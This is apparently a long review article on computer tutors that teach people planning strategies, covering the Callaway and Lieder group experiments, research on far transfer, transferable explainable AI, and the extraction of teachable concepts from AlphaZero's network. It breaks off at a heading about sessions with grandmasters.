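1. Take the player's belief b, meaning everything they have uncovered so far, and find the Q value of each click they could make and of stopping. The program has already calculated these values while searching for the best strategy.
2. Work out how much the player's choice c gives away, which is loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c), where the maximum is over all the available choices c′.
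3. If the loss is zero, let the player continue. Otherwise, stop the game for 2 + a × loss seconds.
4. During the wait, highlight the places that would have been best to click, or tell the player that they should already have stopped.

Callaway and colleagues set the factor a so that a player who moves without looking at anything waits 42 seconds. In the version with the largest amounts at the far end, the best strategy earns about $40 a round and moving blindly earns nothing on average, so a is about one second per dollar. Other mistakes then lead to these waits:

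| Mistake | Average loss | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Moving without clicking | $40 | 42 seconds |
| Moving after one click, which showed +24 at an end point | about $15 | about 17 seconds |
| Starting with a place next to the spider | at most $1 | at most 3 seconds |
| Clicking again after finding +48 | at most $1 | at most 3 seconds |

Looking at nearby places first is a minor mistake, so the tutor imposes only a short delay for it. If a player looks at the three nearest places and then moves, the tutor makes them wait up to three seconds for each click and about 40 seconds for moving too soon.

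The tutor can't correct planning that people do in their heads. Callaway and colleagues suggest tracking people's eye movements, or showing each amount only briefly so that people have to click again whenever they want to use it. They also point out that people now make many decisions on computers, where a program can record what they look at. For example, admissions software could give officers feedback on whether they look first at an applicant's gender or qualifications. UCLA's project page describes a similar desktop app that tells people how well they are staying focused on their goals.

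### Learning how to think from rewards

The tutor's design is based on a theory about how people learn planning strategies. According to this theory, people learn how to think partly in the same way they learn how to act, by repeating the mental steps that have worked well. Callaway and colleagues call this metacognitive reinforcement learning. If the theory is right, methods that help robots learn from rewards should also help people learn to plan. One of these methods is reward shaping, in which a trainer adds rewards or penalties to guide the learner towards good behaviour.

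Without such guidance, the spider game is confusing to learn from. Each click costs $1 immediately, but any benefit comes only after the player has moved, when it is hard to tell which click was responsible. Luck can also mislead players, because half of all end points hold a gain. A player who never looks at anything will often do well and may decide that looking is a waste of money.

The tutor's penalties are easier to learn from. They follow each choice immediately, and they depend on what the player knew at the time, so a lucky guess leads to the same 42-second wait as an unlucky one. The Q values also take later clicks into account, so a player who only tries to avoid the next wait will end up using the best strategy.

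*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) extends the theory of learning from consequences beyond planning games to moral decisions. But a tutor could work even if the theory were wrong, because it also shows people the right answer. They could copy that answer or work out which choices earn good feedback.

### Results in the spider game

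In their first experiment, Callaway and colleagues divided 151 people from Mechanical Turk into three groups. Everyone played 10 practice rounds and then 20 test rounds without feedback, and earned a bonus of one cent for every $5 they won in the test. The scores below are scaled so that choosing a path at random averages 0 and the best strategy averages 100.

| Feedback during practice | Test score | 95% confidence interval | Test rounds in which people clicked an end point first |
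|---|---|---|---|
| On clicks | 94.4 | 89.1 to 98.5 | 97.7% |
| On moves | 73.5 | 61.8 to 83.9 | 64.5% |
| None | 77.0 | 66.2 to 86.8 | 66.1% |

People taught by the tutor earned about $37.70 a round, compared with about $30.80 for people who had practised without feedback. The tutored group's advantage over each of the other two groups was statistically significant, but the small difference between those two groups was not.

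Feedback on moves was a weak baseline because it could penalise someone for planning well, as could the feedback that Skirzyński and colleagues compared with their flowcharts. The comparison with practice alone is more informative.

The tutor seems to have taught people only to look at the far end first. People who did this scored 67 points more on average than people who didn't. The tutor raised the share of rounds that started this way by about 32 percentage points, which would predict a gain of about 21 points. The actual gain was 17. Most people also scored either very high or very low, so the tutor probably helped by getting more people to notice the trick rather than by making everyone slightly better.

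The tutor used ten rounds of waiting and correction to teach something that can be stated in one sentence. The experiment had no group that only read that sentence before playing, so we don't know how much of the benefit required a tutor.

Callaway and colleagues' fourth experiment used a harder test, the constant-variance game, whose best strategy has no short description. They recruited 179 people through Prolific and excluded 16 who might have taken part in an earlier version. People taught by the tutor scored 77.2, compared with 63.0 after feedback on moves and 59.0 after practice alone. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers again set the wait for moving blindly at 42 seconds, although much less money was at stake, so each dollar of loss added about four seconds to the wait instead of one.

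Few people learned the whole strategy. Callaway and colleagues looked for a strategy close to the best one, in which a player finds a branch that starts with a gain, skips ahead to its end points, and tries another branch if neither of them is good. The tutor raised its use from 0.6% to 16.8%. Even if people had scored 100 whenever they used this strategy and no better than untrained players otherwise, its use would explain only about 7 of the 18 points they gained. Most of the improvement must have come from people who planned better without reaching that strategy.

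The tutor's pupils also seem to have done better than people who played the same game with a flowchart in front of them. The flowchart users' median score was 66.5% of the optimum. But the untrained players in the flowchart experiment, at 42.9%, were also much weaker than those in the tutor experiment, and the two experiments measured scores differently. Telling which method works better would require a direct comparison.

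### Waiting and being told

For their sixth experiment, Callaway and colleagues separated the tutor's two ingredients, the wait and the information about what the player should have done. They returned to the game with the largest amounts at the far end, and divided 417 people from Mechanical Turk into four groups of about 104. These were the average scores in 15 test rounds:

| | No information | Information |
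|---|---|---|
| **No penalty** | 75.8 | 71.8 |
| **Delay penalty** | 77.7 | 87.5 |

Only the full feedback was significantly better than no feedback. Its advantage was about 12 points, compared with 17 in the first experiment. The 12-point figure is probably the better estimate, because this experiment had about twice as many people in each group.

The penalty alone did little, probably because a player who has to wait knows that the last click was a mistake but not which of the other places would have been better. Information without the penalty may be too easy to ignore.

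Callaway and colleagues conclude that the delay and the information both matter but that the delay is especially critical. Removing the delay lowered people's scores by 15.7 points, and removing the information lowered them by 9.8. The difference of 5.9 points has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, judging from the groups' confidence intervals, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the delay matters more than the information.

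The way the two parts were combined is also a problem, because the information stayed on the screen for as long as the player had to wait. People who got information without penalties saw it for one second after a mistake, whereas those who got both saw it for at least two seconds longer, and for much longer after a serious mistake. To make up the difference in total time, the researchers had the groups without penalties wait an extra ten seconds between rounds, but by then the information had disappeared.

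The delay may therefore have helped because it was unpleasant, as the theory of reinforcement suggests, or because it gave people time to study the correction. Testing a group that saw the information for just as long, but with no mention of a penalty, would help distinguish these explanations. This matters for tutor design because people may accept a pause for reading more willingly than a punishment.

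### Demonstrations for larger problems

The original tutor needs exact Q values, which a computer can calculate only for small problems. Consul and colleagues wanted to teach their hierarchical strategy, in which people choose a goal first and then plan the route to it, in a much larger game about routing an aeroplane. Their tutor demonstrates the strategy step by step, showing people what to look at and where to go, instead of giving feedback on their clicks. In the group's earlier research, demonstrations had worked as well as immediate feedback.

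In the first experiment, the aeroplane could reach ten final destinations, each by nine routes of four to six steps. Amounts varied more the farther they were from the start. Consul and colleagues recruited 168 people and excluded seven who rarely clicked. One group watched three demonstrations of how to choose a destination, three of how to plan the route and four of the whole strategy. This group averaged 204 points per round over 15 test rounds, which was significantly higher, by about 15%, than the 177 averaged by people who had practised ten times on their own.

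Two other groups trained with older methods and did no better than people who had practised alone. One watched demonstrations of a strategy for a version with two destinations, and the other used the feedback tutor on a three-step game and averaged 167 points. Only the new tutor trained people on the task they would face in the test, which was too large for the older methods. The result therefore mainly shows how useful it is to have a method that can handle a problem of that size, and it is not evidence that demonstrations are better than feedback.

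In the second experiment, every route to a destination now passed through a place that had a one in ten chance of holding a loss of 1,500 points. Anyone who didn't check that place saved a fee of 10 points but lost 150 on average. The right strategy was to choose a destination, check the dangerous place on the way and switch to another destination if the loss was there. In simulations, this strategy earned an average of 51 points a round, while the version that never switched lost 80.

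Consul and colleagues analysed results from 169 people, each of whom played five test rounds. Those who had watched demonstrations with switching did significantly better than all the other groups. They outperformed people who had practised alone by 0.51 standard deviations, and people who had watched the version that never switched by 0.72. The larger gap with the second group suggests that a tutor with a bad strategy may be worse than no tutor. The researchers had excluded 30 people, or 15%, for making no clicks in more than half of the test rounds. Since training can change how much people click, these exclusions may have affected the comparison.

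### Learning to look twice

Heindrich and colleagues returned to feedback with a tutor for a 60-airport version of the aeroplane game, in which each look gives only a rough estimate and people can look at the same airport repeatedly. With so many options, learners who chose freely would make dozens of mistakes before happening on a good place to look. The tutor therefore starts with a small problem and a few options, an approach the psychologist B. F. Skinner developed to train animals and called shaping.

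People began with eight places and a choice between two looks, one of which was the best available. They then chose among three looks with 16 places and four looks with 30 places, before practising on the full map. At each size, they watched one demonstration and did two rounds with feedback. A poor choice led to a three-second wait, and trying to stop too soon led to one of up to seven seconds. The round then continued, so that everyone experienced the complete strategy.

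Heindrich and colleagues excluded 37 of the 330 participants by rules they had set in advance. The rest played ten test rounds without help. One control group had practised alone, and another had used a dummy tutor that looked similar to the real one but offered random choices and gave random feedback.

| | Tutor | Dummy tutor | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, after fees | 22.67 | 14.11 | 11.46 |
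| People who usually planned from the far end backwards | 71.4% | 43.1% | 16.1% |
| Median click agreement | 32% | 25% | 12% |
| Average agreement on whether to look at a place again | 18% | 9% | 8% |

The tutor's pupils did significantly better than both control groups on all four measures. They also matched the algorithm that taught them, which had a median of 22.41 on the same rounds, although they agreed with fewer than a third of its clicks.

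This was possible because each look took only about 0.05 points off the score, so 20 unnecessary looks lost only one point. The most common mistake among the tutor's pupils, made in 69% of the test rounds, was to look at too many final destinations before settling on one. In a task where each look took off many more points, the same habit could have wiped out much of their gain. The tutor also taught an early version of the algorithm that scored 5.6 points less than the current one in simulations, so pupils could match it without playing as well as possible.

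People found it hardest to learn when to take a second look at an option. The algorithm does this when the estimates for the best options are close and still uncertain. The screen showed the current estimate for each airport, so people didn't have to calculate it, but they still had to consider how reliable it was. In all three groups, the median agreement with the algorithm on when to look again was zero.

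The dummy tutor is a useful control because it introduced people to the map without teaching them the strategy. More than 40% of its pupils still worked out that they should start at the far end, perhaps because the random looks had shown them that the amounts varied most there. But their scores were not significantly better than those of people who had practised alone.

### Asking the right expert

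Lieder's group has also built a tutor for a more realistic decision, an Iranian financial institution's choice between five projects. It teaches people to ask one of the two most reliable experts to rate a project's organisational readiness. If the rating is five, people learn to get a second opinion, and if it is lower, to try another project.

The researchers recruited 301 people online, with an average age of 29, to play the decision-maker. In each round, people could pay for up to five ratings. One group practised with the tutor, on seven problems with two projects and three problems with all five. The number of questions they could choose from rose from one to nine. After a poor choice, the tutor showed them a better one and made them wait briefly. As before, a second group had no tutor and a third had a dummy tutor that gave random feedback. Everyone then worked on ten new problems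 alone.

| | Score | Click agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 0.33 | 43% |
| Dummy tutor | 0.02 | 27% |
| No tutor | −0.02 | 25% |
| The algorithm on the same problems | 1.17 | – |

A score of 0 is the average for asking questions at random, and one unit is a standard deviation. The tutor's pupils did significantly better than both other groups, which did no better than random questioning. But training closed only about 29% of the gap between untrained people and the algorithm. The remaining gap is more serious than the low click agreement in the aeroplane game, because here people's departures from the strategy clearly lowered their scores.

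The researchers broke the strategy down to see which parts people had learned:

| Step | Tutor | No tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Put the first question to one of the two most reliable experts | 73% | 43% |
| Ask first about organisational readiness | 64% | 43% |
| Do both | 56% | 33% |
| Move to another project after a rating below five | 65% | 65% |
| Ask about the same project again after a five | 11% | 7% |

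The tutor taught many people which question to ask first. It did not affect whether they moved on after a disappointing rating, which people may do naturally. Untrained people asked the right first question in a third of the rounds. Someone choosing at random would do so in one round out of 18, since two of the six experts and one of the six criteria are right. Yet untrained people's final scores were no better than random, so asking the right first question was not enough to score well.

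The trained group took the second-opinion step in only 11% of their rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because the step is correct only after a rating of five, and the researchers do not make clear whether they counted only rounds with that rating. If they counted every round with a good first question, even a perfect pupil would have scored well below 100%. Either way, the trained group was only four percentage points ahead of people who had no tutor, so they learned little about this part of the strategy.

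The step is also harder to discover than the others. A pupil can practise it only when an expert gives the top rating, which may happen just a few times in ten rounds. Confirming a top rating is useful because even a reliable expert can be wrong, but it can seem like a waste of one of five questions. Telling a pupil which question to ask next does not explain why the check is useful.

Callaway and colleagues suggest adding explanations to the feedback, which a program could generate by comparing the features of the best choice and the learner's choice. For example, it could point out that the learner had looked at an immediate outcome when a final outcome would have been more useful. The project tutor would be a good place to try this because its whole strategy fits into a few sentences, but learners had to infer it from corrections to individual questions. Adding one group that read those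 sentences before practising and another that only read them would show how much the explanation and the practice each contribute.

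## Whether a learned strategy carries over to new tasks

In most of these experiments, people practised and were tested on the same kind of problem. The hidden amounts changed each round, so nobody could do well by memorising them, but the layout and the best strategy stayed the same. Good results therefore show that people learned the strategy, but not that they would use it in other kinds of planning. Callaway and colleagues consider limited transfer beyond the trained task one of the main obstacles to teaching decision strategies.

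Near transfer is the use of a learned strategy in a harder version of the training task, and far transfer is its use in a task that looks quite different. Retention is continued use after a delay. The boundary between near and far transfer is partly a matter of judgement. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) gives the examples of studying algebra to get better at geometry, which is near transfer, and studying algebra to get better at Chinese, which is far transfer. By that standard, transfer between two planning tasks is fairly near, even if the tasks look nothing alike.

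### Why psychologists expect little far transfer

According to the common-elements theory, which goes back to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, training in one activity helps with another to the extent that the two share features. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, compared this theory with the results of experiments in which children and young adolescents took chess or music lessons or trained their working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. On average, chess improved other skills by 0.34 standard deviations, music by 0.16 and memory training by 0.12.

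Most of these gains disappeared in the better experiments, which had an active control group. People in an active control group did a different activity, so they could also feel the excitement of something new and expect to improve. Those in a passive control group did nothing special. Music lessons had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations compared with passive control groups but only 0.03 compared with active ones. For working memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one of the chess experiments had an active control group, and the effect in that experiment was 0.10. Working memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of control group.

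Gobet and Sala later combined 14 such analyses, with a total of 21,968 participants, and added video games and exercise games. Far transfer initially averaged 0.12 standard deviations, but it fell to zero when they counted only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Near transfer remained after these adjustments.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions more recently. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight trials in people with mild cognitive impairment. Far transfer just after training averaged 0.23 standard deviations but fell to 0.00 without one unusual trial. At least 12 weeks after training, both near and far transfer were close to zero, though few trials followed people that long. *The effectiveness of serious games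 for training of attention and executive functions*, a systematic review of training games, reports far transfer in only three of nine studies. In another of the nine, people did better on tests of attention, but clinicians saw no reduction in their everyday ADHD symptoms.

The most striking result suggesting that training does carry over comes from a large American trial that began in the late 1990s. Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) linked the records of 2,021 participants to two decades of health insurance claims in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*. Some participants had practised spotting objects on a screen at increasing speed, with booster sessions about one and three years later. Their rate of dementia diagnoses was about 25% lower than the control group's.

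This comparison has two weaknesses. The control group was passive, and only people who had finished at least eight of the ten original sessions could get boosters, so the booster group may have been unusually healthy or diligent. The booster group's rate was 19% lower than that of people who qualified for boosters but did not receive them, and the confidence interval just reached zero difference.

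Even if the effect of speed training is real, it provides little evidence about teaching strategies. In the same trial, one group learned memory techniques and another practised finding patterns, which are both closer to what a planning tutor does. Neither group had a significantly lower rate of dementia. *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the research, suggests that speed training may have worked because it relies on automatic rather than deliberate thinking.

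There is therefore little reason to expect a planning game to make people better at thinking in general. But a tutor for the spider game is only meant to teach one rule, which is to look at the final destinations first. If the common-elements theory is right, people could apply this rule to any task in which the final outcomes vary most, as long as they notice the resemblance.

### A harder game and a day's delay

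Callaway and colleagues tested near transfer in their second experiment. Everyone practised on the three-step spider game, and one group received the tutor's feedback on their clicks. All participants then planned flights for an aeroplane through a network of airports, without feedback. Each flight had five steps, and each look cost $3 instead of $1. From the first step to the last, the standard deviation of the gains and losses was $1, $2, $4, $8 and $32. The researchers chose these amounts so that checking the final destinations first would still be close to the best strategy.

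The third experiment was the same, except that people took the test at least 24 hours after practising. Each of these two experiments started with 297 participants. The table also includes the first experiment, in which people took the test on the spider game itself, and the fifth, in which they planned a road trip. The scores are again scaled so that random choice averages 0 and the best strategy averages 100, except that in the flight and road-trip tasks, 100 is the average for a strategy much like the tutor's.

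| Test | Feedback on clicks | Feedback on moves | No feedback | Lead of feedback on clicks over no feedback, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 0.59 |
| Five-step flights | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 0.44 |
| Five-step flights, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 0.69 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 | 0.18 |

In both flight experiments, the tutor's pupils did significantly better than both other groups. They outscored people who had practised without feedback by 17 points when tested the same day, about the same lead as in the spider game, and by 24 points when tested a day later. The two experiments had different participants and each average could easily be off by several points, so the larger lead doesn't mean that waiting helped.

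Of the 297 people in the third experiment, 248 came back for the test a day later. Dropout was similar in every group, between 16% and 18%, so the loss of weaker pupils is unlikely to be the only reason the tutor did well. But a day is a short time to remember one simple rule. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found that their training in turning probabilities into counts still worked after three months.

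The control groups in these experiments had also practised only on the small game. In Consul and colleagues' first aeroplane experiment, however, the control group practised on the large game, and people trained by a tutor on the three-step game did no better than that group. Training on a small game may therefore be no better than practising the task people will face, when they can practise it.

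### From the spider game to a road trip

Callaway and colleagues' fifth experiment tested far transfer with 963 people in four groups. Three groups practised on the spider game, one with feedback on their clicks, one with feedback on their moves and one with no feedback. The fourth watched a video about making if–then plans. Everyone then planned eight road trips to a city with an airport, in a task like the one Becker and colleagues used to test their instructions.

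This version of the road trip was quite unlike the spider game. People had to keep costs down instead of collecting rewards, and they typed city names instead of clicking on places. They were also under time pressure, because an imaginary internet café charged them 25 cents a second. The two tasks shared one important feature, which nobody told the participants about. Hotels in airport cities cost between $100 and $380, while all the others cost between $130 and $145, so it was best to check the airport cities first.

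People taught by the tutor scored 52.2 points, compared with 43.9 for those who had practised without feedback and 42.4 for those who had watched the video. Both differences were statistically significant in one-tailed tests, which the researchers had announced in advance. These tests consider only differences in the predicted direction, which makes it easier for a result to count as significant. With the more usual two-tailed test, the lead over practice without feedback would only just have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.046 against a threshold of 0.05.

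The lead over people who had received feedback on their moves was 3.4 points, which was not significant even with a one-tailed test. Gobet and Sala recommend giving the control group a demanding activity that people expect to help and that lacks only the ingredient under test. Feedback on moves comes closest to that standard. By this comparison, Callaway and colleagues found clear near transfer but did not establish far transfer. They did not rule out far transfer, because the lead has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

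The conditions were also unusually favourable. People planned the road trips straight after practising, in the same online session. Between the two tasks, the researchers told them that the spider game was a metaphor for life, asked them what lesson they had learned, and had them describe how they could apply it to planning a road trip. Few people get such a strong hint when they face a new decision. Callaway and colleagues think the effect they measured is probably an upper limit on the effect outside the laboratory.

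### How the rule carried over

Callaway and colleagues attribute the tutor's benefit in all of these experiments to planning backward, which means looking at a possible final destination first. They used a statistical method to separate the effect of this habit from the tutor's other effects. In the road trip, the habit accounted for a gain of 12.9 points, and everything else for a loss of 3.8 points that was not statistically significant.

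By the end of their practice on the spider game, almost all of the tutor's pupils were planning backward, compared with about half of the others. On the first trip of the new road-trip task, the rate dropped sharply in every group. Over all eight trips, the tutor's pupils planned backward, by checking an airport hotel first, 46.3% of the time, compared with 39.4% for both of the other groups that had played the spider game and 23.5% for people who had watched the video.

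The habit of checking an airport hotel first explains the tutor's advantage over the video better than its advantage over practice without feedback. People taught by the tutor checked an airport hotel first only seven percentage points more often than people who practiced without feedback, but they scored eight points higher. For the habit to explain that whole difference, trips that began this way would have to score about 120 points more than trips that didn't, which is more than the gap between random choice and the benchmark strategy. Some people may have checked the airport hotels early but not first, and some of the difference may be due to chance. The difference of seven percentage points would also not be significant in a two-tailed test.

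### Using the rule where it doesn't fit

People can also overuse a learned strategy. In a seventh experiment, people kept using the tutor's strategy after Callaway and colleagues moved them to an environment where it was neither especially good nor especially bad. The researchers conclude that people had learned a definite rule for planning but had gained little insight into how the environment worked. Someone with that insight would know that the rule is good because the final outcomes vary most, and would look elsewhere when the final outcomes don't vary most.

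The three versions of the spider game show how much this matters. Suppose a player always checks end points until the highest possible amount appears, and then goes to the best one they have seen. The odds of the game give these average scores:

| Where the amounts vary most | Player who always checks end points | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | $39.7 | $39.97 |
| Equally everywhere | $5.7 | $9.33 |
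| Next to the start | $0.3 | $30.14 |

The rule that was nearly perfect when the large amounts were at the end of the web is worth almost nothing when they are next to the start, because the player pays more than $3 a round to compare amounts of $4 at most.

The seventh experiment doesn't show that people would keep using the rule when it does that much harm. The rule did little harm in the environment tested, so people had little reason to give it up. A player who kept losing money might soon try something else, but a person choosing a career or an investment may not find out for years that they looked at the wrong things first. Callaway and colleagues think people need a way to learn when the strategy applies before anyone uses such tutors in the real world.

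Another possible remedy is to make the practice task more like real life. In their eighth experiment, Callaway and colleagues found that the training task has to be complex enough to include the essential structure of the environment where people will use the strategy, but that further complexity brings diminishing benefits. The possible loss of 1,500 points in Consul and colleagues' second aeroplane game is an essential feature that the three-step spider game lacks, so a player could master the spider game without learning to check for disasters on the way. Adding one dangerous place to the web might fix this, though adding more branches would not.

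### Training people on the real task

Callaway and colleagues suggest avoiding the need for far transfer by giving people feedback on the decisions they actually have to make, or on very similar ones. Sala and Gobet give similar advice for education in general, arguing that the most effective way to acquire a skill is to train that skill. Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, note that training aimed at a specific task has had more promising results than general training. For example, practice in holding back a response has helped people decide whether to shoot. But training with a specific aim does not always work. In their own randomised trial, online practice in holding back responses had little effect even on related tasks.

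Heindrich and colleagues describe the planning tasks in earlier research as artificial. The later tutors from Lieder's group, for handling unreliable information and for choosing projects, are more realistic, but the researchers tested people only on new problems of the kind they had practised. The results show how well people learn a more realistic task, not whether they use the strategy at work. To test that, researchers could train managers on simulated projects and record, some weeks later, which experts they consult about real ones.

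Training people separately for each task is also expensive. According to *transfer learning in humans*, a review on the forum LessWrong, passing on expert knowledge within one field has a high fixed cost because someone has to interview the experts and create a curriculum. A program that finds strategies automatically could reduce this cost, but someone still has to model each task and find a way to observe how people think about it. That work may be worthwhile for admissions officers, who make the same kind of decision hundreds of times a year, but it is much less practical for choosing a mortgage, which most people do only a few times in their lives.

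### Teaching people when a strategy applies

For rare decisions, people need to recognise for themselves which strategy fits. Callaway and colleagues suggest highlighting the features of a problem that the best strategy relies on. A tutor could also mix rounds that have the large amounts at the far end with rounds that have them next to the start, and ask players before each round where the amounts vary most. Players could then learn the more general rule of looking first where the amounts vary most, which is good advice in both versions.

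Such a rule is harder to use because people have to work out where the outcomes differ most. In the spider game, they can learn this from a few rounds, but a borrower has to know something about interest rates and how soon they will pay off the loan. To learn to recognise suitable situations, people therefore need some knowledge of the field as well as practice with the strategy.

The questions people answered before the road trips were a small step in this direction, since they encouraged people to think about where the lesson might apply. But every group answered them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they helped. Running it again with and without the questions would be an easy way to find out.

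### Carrying over an understanding of an AI system

People who work with several AI systems face a related problem, because what they learn about one system may not be true of another. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) studied how to help them in *Transferable XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI). In one experiment, 400 people learned to predict an AI system's outputs for two related tasks, such as estimating a patient's risk of diabetes and of heart disease. An explanation of the first task gave each factor, such as age or blood sugar, a weight showing how strongly it raises or lowers the estimate.

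For the second task, some people got no explanation, some saw only the weights for the first task, and some saw a separate list of new weights. A fourth group saw how each weight changes from one task to the other:

new weight = scale × old weight.

Body mass index, for example, keeps about the same weight from diabetes to heart disease, while the weight of age becomes 1.6 times as large. The weight of average blood sugar becomes 5.1 times smaller and changes direction, so that higher blood sugar lowers the estimate. The method keeps as many scales as possible close to 1 so that people have few changes to remember.

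The group that saw the scales understood the second task best. They came closest to the explained estimates and were best at describing how the weights differed between the tasks. In a smaller study with 16 students, those who got no explanation of the second task tended to apply the weights from the first one unchanged, which is much like using a planning rule where it doesn't fit.

However, Wang and colleagues measured how well people could predict the AI system, not how well they could judge a patient's risk. Someone who applies a planning strategy to a new task doesn't need to understand the program that found it, but does need to judge whether the strategy suits the task.

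The experiment still gives some reason to teach people when a strategy applies, because people adapted better when they knew exactly what had changed. But they had a list of the changes, prepared for those two tasks. Someone who has learned to plan backward and faces an unfamiliar decision has to notice the differences without one.

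## Teaching grandmasters chess ideas taken from AlphaZero

In the planning games, researchers wrote down the decision problem, set a penalty for each step of thinking and searched for the strategy that scored best after the penalties. Nobody has done this for chess. The program AlphaZero plays far better than any human, but its strategy is inside a neural network that Google DeepMind trained only to win, without favouring ideas that a person could learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network for ideas missing from human games and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

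### What AlphaZero knows about chess

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each possible next move and a prediction of how the game will end. The search follows promising moves and likely replies, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and revises the move probabilities. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Training repeatedly adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its predictions closer to the results of the games.

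*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether the network had developed human chess ideas on its own. Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers called activations. For each known concept they tested, such as having both bishops, the researchers looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that predicted whether, or how strongly, the concept was present. They tested 116 concepts of their own, as well as parts of the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to judge positions.

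Many of the concepts were predictable, though most became predictable only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network's implied piece values also settled close to those beginners learn. AlphaZero had therefore rediscovered a good deal of human chess knowledge by itself.

This method can find only concepts that people can already define. For most of these concepts, the predictions stopped improving about halfway through the network. When McGrath and colleagues used a program to search for patterns without specifying them in advance, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network, and five of the nine researchers later worked with Schut on that question.

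### Finding an idea without a name

Schut and colleagues represent each concept by a concept vector, a direction in the network's activations. To find new concepts, they started from AlphaZero's plans. They compared two versions of the program whose Elo ratings differed by 75 points, which means the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions preferred different moves, because the choice there probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

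For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line that it rated worse. They ignored pairs with similar ratings, where the preference might be arbitrary. If the better line follows an idea that the worse line lacks, some combination of activations should be consistently higher along the better line. The program therefore solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T.

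Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the better line, zₜ⁻ is the list after t moves of the worse line, and T is the length of the lines. The concept vector v gives a weight to each activation, and v · z is the weighted sum, which measures how strongly the concept is present. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this total small makes most weights zero, so the vector includes few irrelevant activations. Finding v is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably.

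The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. Schut and colleagues also compared the better line with worse lines that branch off after one or more moves. A vector that has to satisfy all these comparisons is less likely to reflect a coincidence in one of them.

As the paper prints the condition, a vector of zeros would satisfy it and have the smallest possible total. A working version needs a margin, for example that the weighted sum must be at least 1 higher on the better line. Suppose that a layer has only two activations and that each line is two moves long:

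| | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | (2, 1) |
| After move 2 | (6, 2) | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |

The first activation is 2 higher on the better line in both comparisons, while the second is higher in one and lower in the other. Any weight on the second activation would therefore widen the gap between the lines in one comparison and narrow it in the other. The smallest vector that satisfies the condition is v = (½, 0). It scores the better line 2.5 in the first comparison and 3 in the second, and the worse line 1.5 and 2. The concept in this example is whatever the first activation measures.

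The AlphaZero layers in the study had up to 16,384 activations. With so many, a program can probably find a vector that separates almost any small set of preferred lines from worse ones, so finding one is weak evidence that it represents a chess idea. The researchers therefore looked for other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They called these positions prototypes and used them as teaching examples and test questions.

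### Keeping ideas that are teachable and new

Schut and colleagues first tested whether another network could learn each concept. As the student, they used the latest saved version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training whose top move matched the finished program's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

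The students learned much faster from the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of them, the students reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Selecting for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

When tested on random positions, the students trained on prototypes also did better than those trained on random positions. The prototypes seem to have been good chess lessons in general, so some of the improvement on a concept's test positions may not have come from learning that concept. A network is also a poor substitute for a person, because it can learn a pattern that is too complicated for anyone to remember or recognise at the board.

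To test for novelty, the researchers fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then measured how well each set of directions could reproduce the concept vector:

novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖².

The hᵢ are the first k directions from human games, and the aᵢ are the first k from AlphaZero's games. The program chooses the weights βᵢ and γᵢ that bring each sum as close to v as possible, so each term is the remaining error. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept more closely than those from human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried.

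In the two-dimensional example, suppose that k is 1, that the human direction is (0, 1) and that AlphaZero's is (0.8, 0.6). The human direction is perpendicular to v = (½, 0), so the error is the full squared length of v, 0.25. The best multiple of AlphaZero's direction is (0.32, 0.24), which leaves an error of 0.18² + 0.24² = 0.09. The novelty score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so the concept passes.

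This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first test and 17 or 18 passed both.

To show that AlphaZero has knowledge to offer, the researchers point out that its games vary in more directions than grandmasters' games do. In one late layer of its network, they counted 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of only 5%. In the layer that produces the moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544, a difference of only 3%. The measure also reflects only what people play, and a grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock. Only the best players can tell whether an idea is new to them.

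### Three sessions with grandmasters

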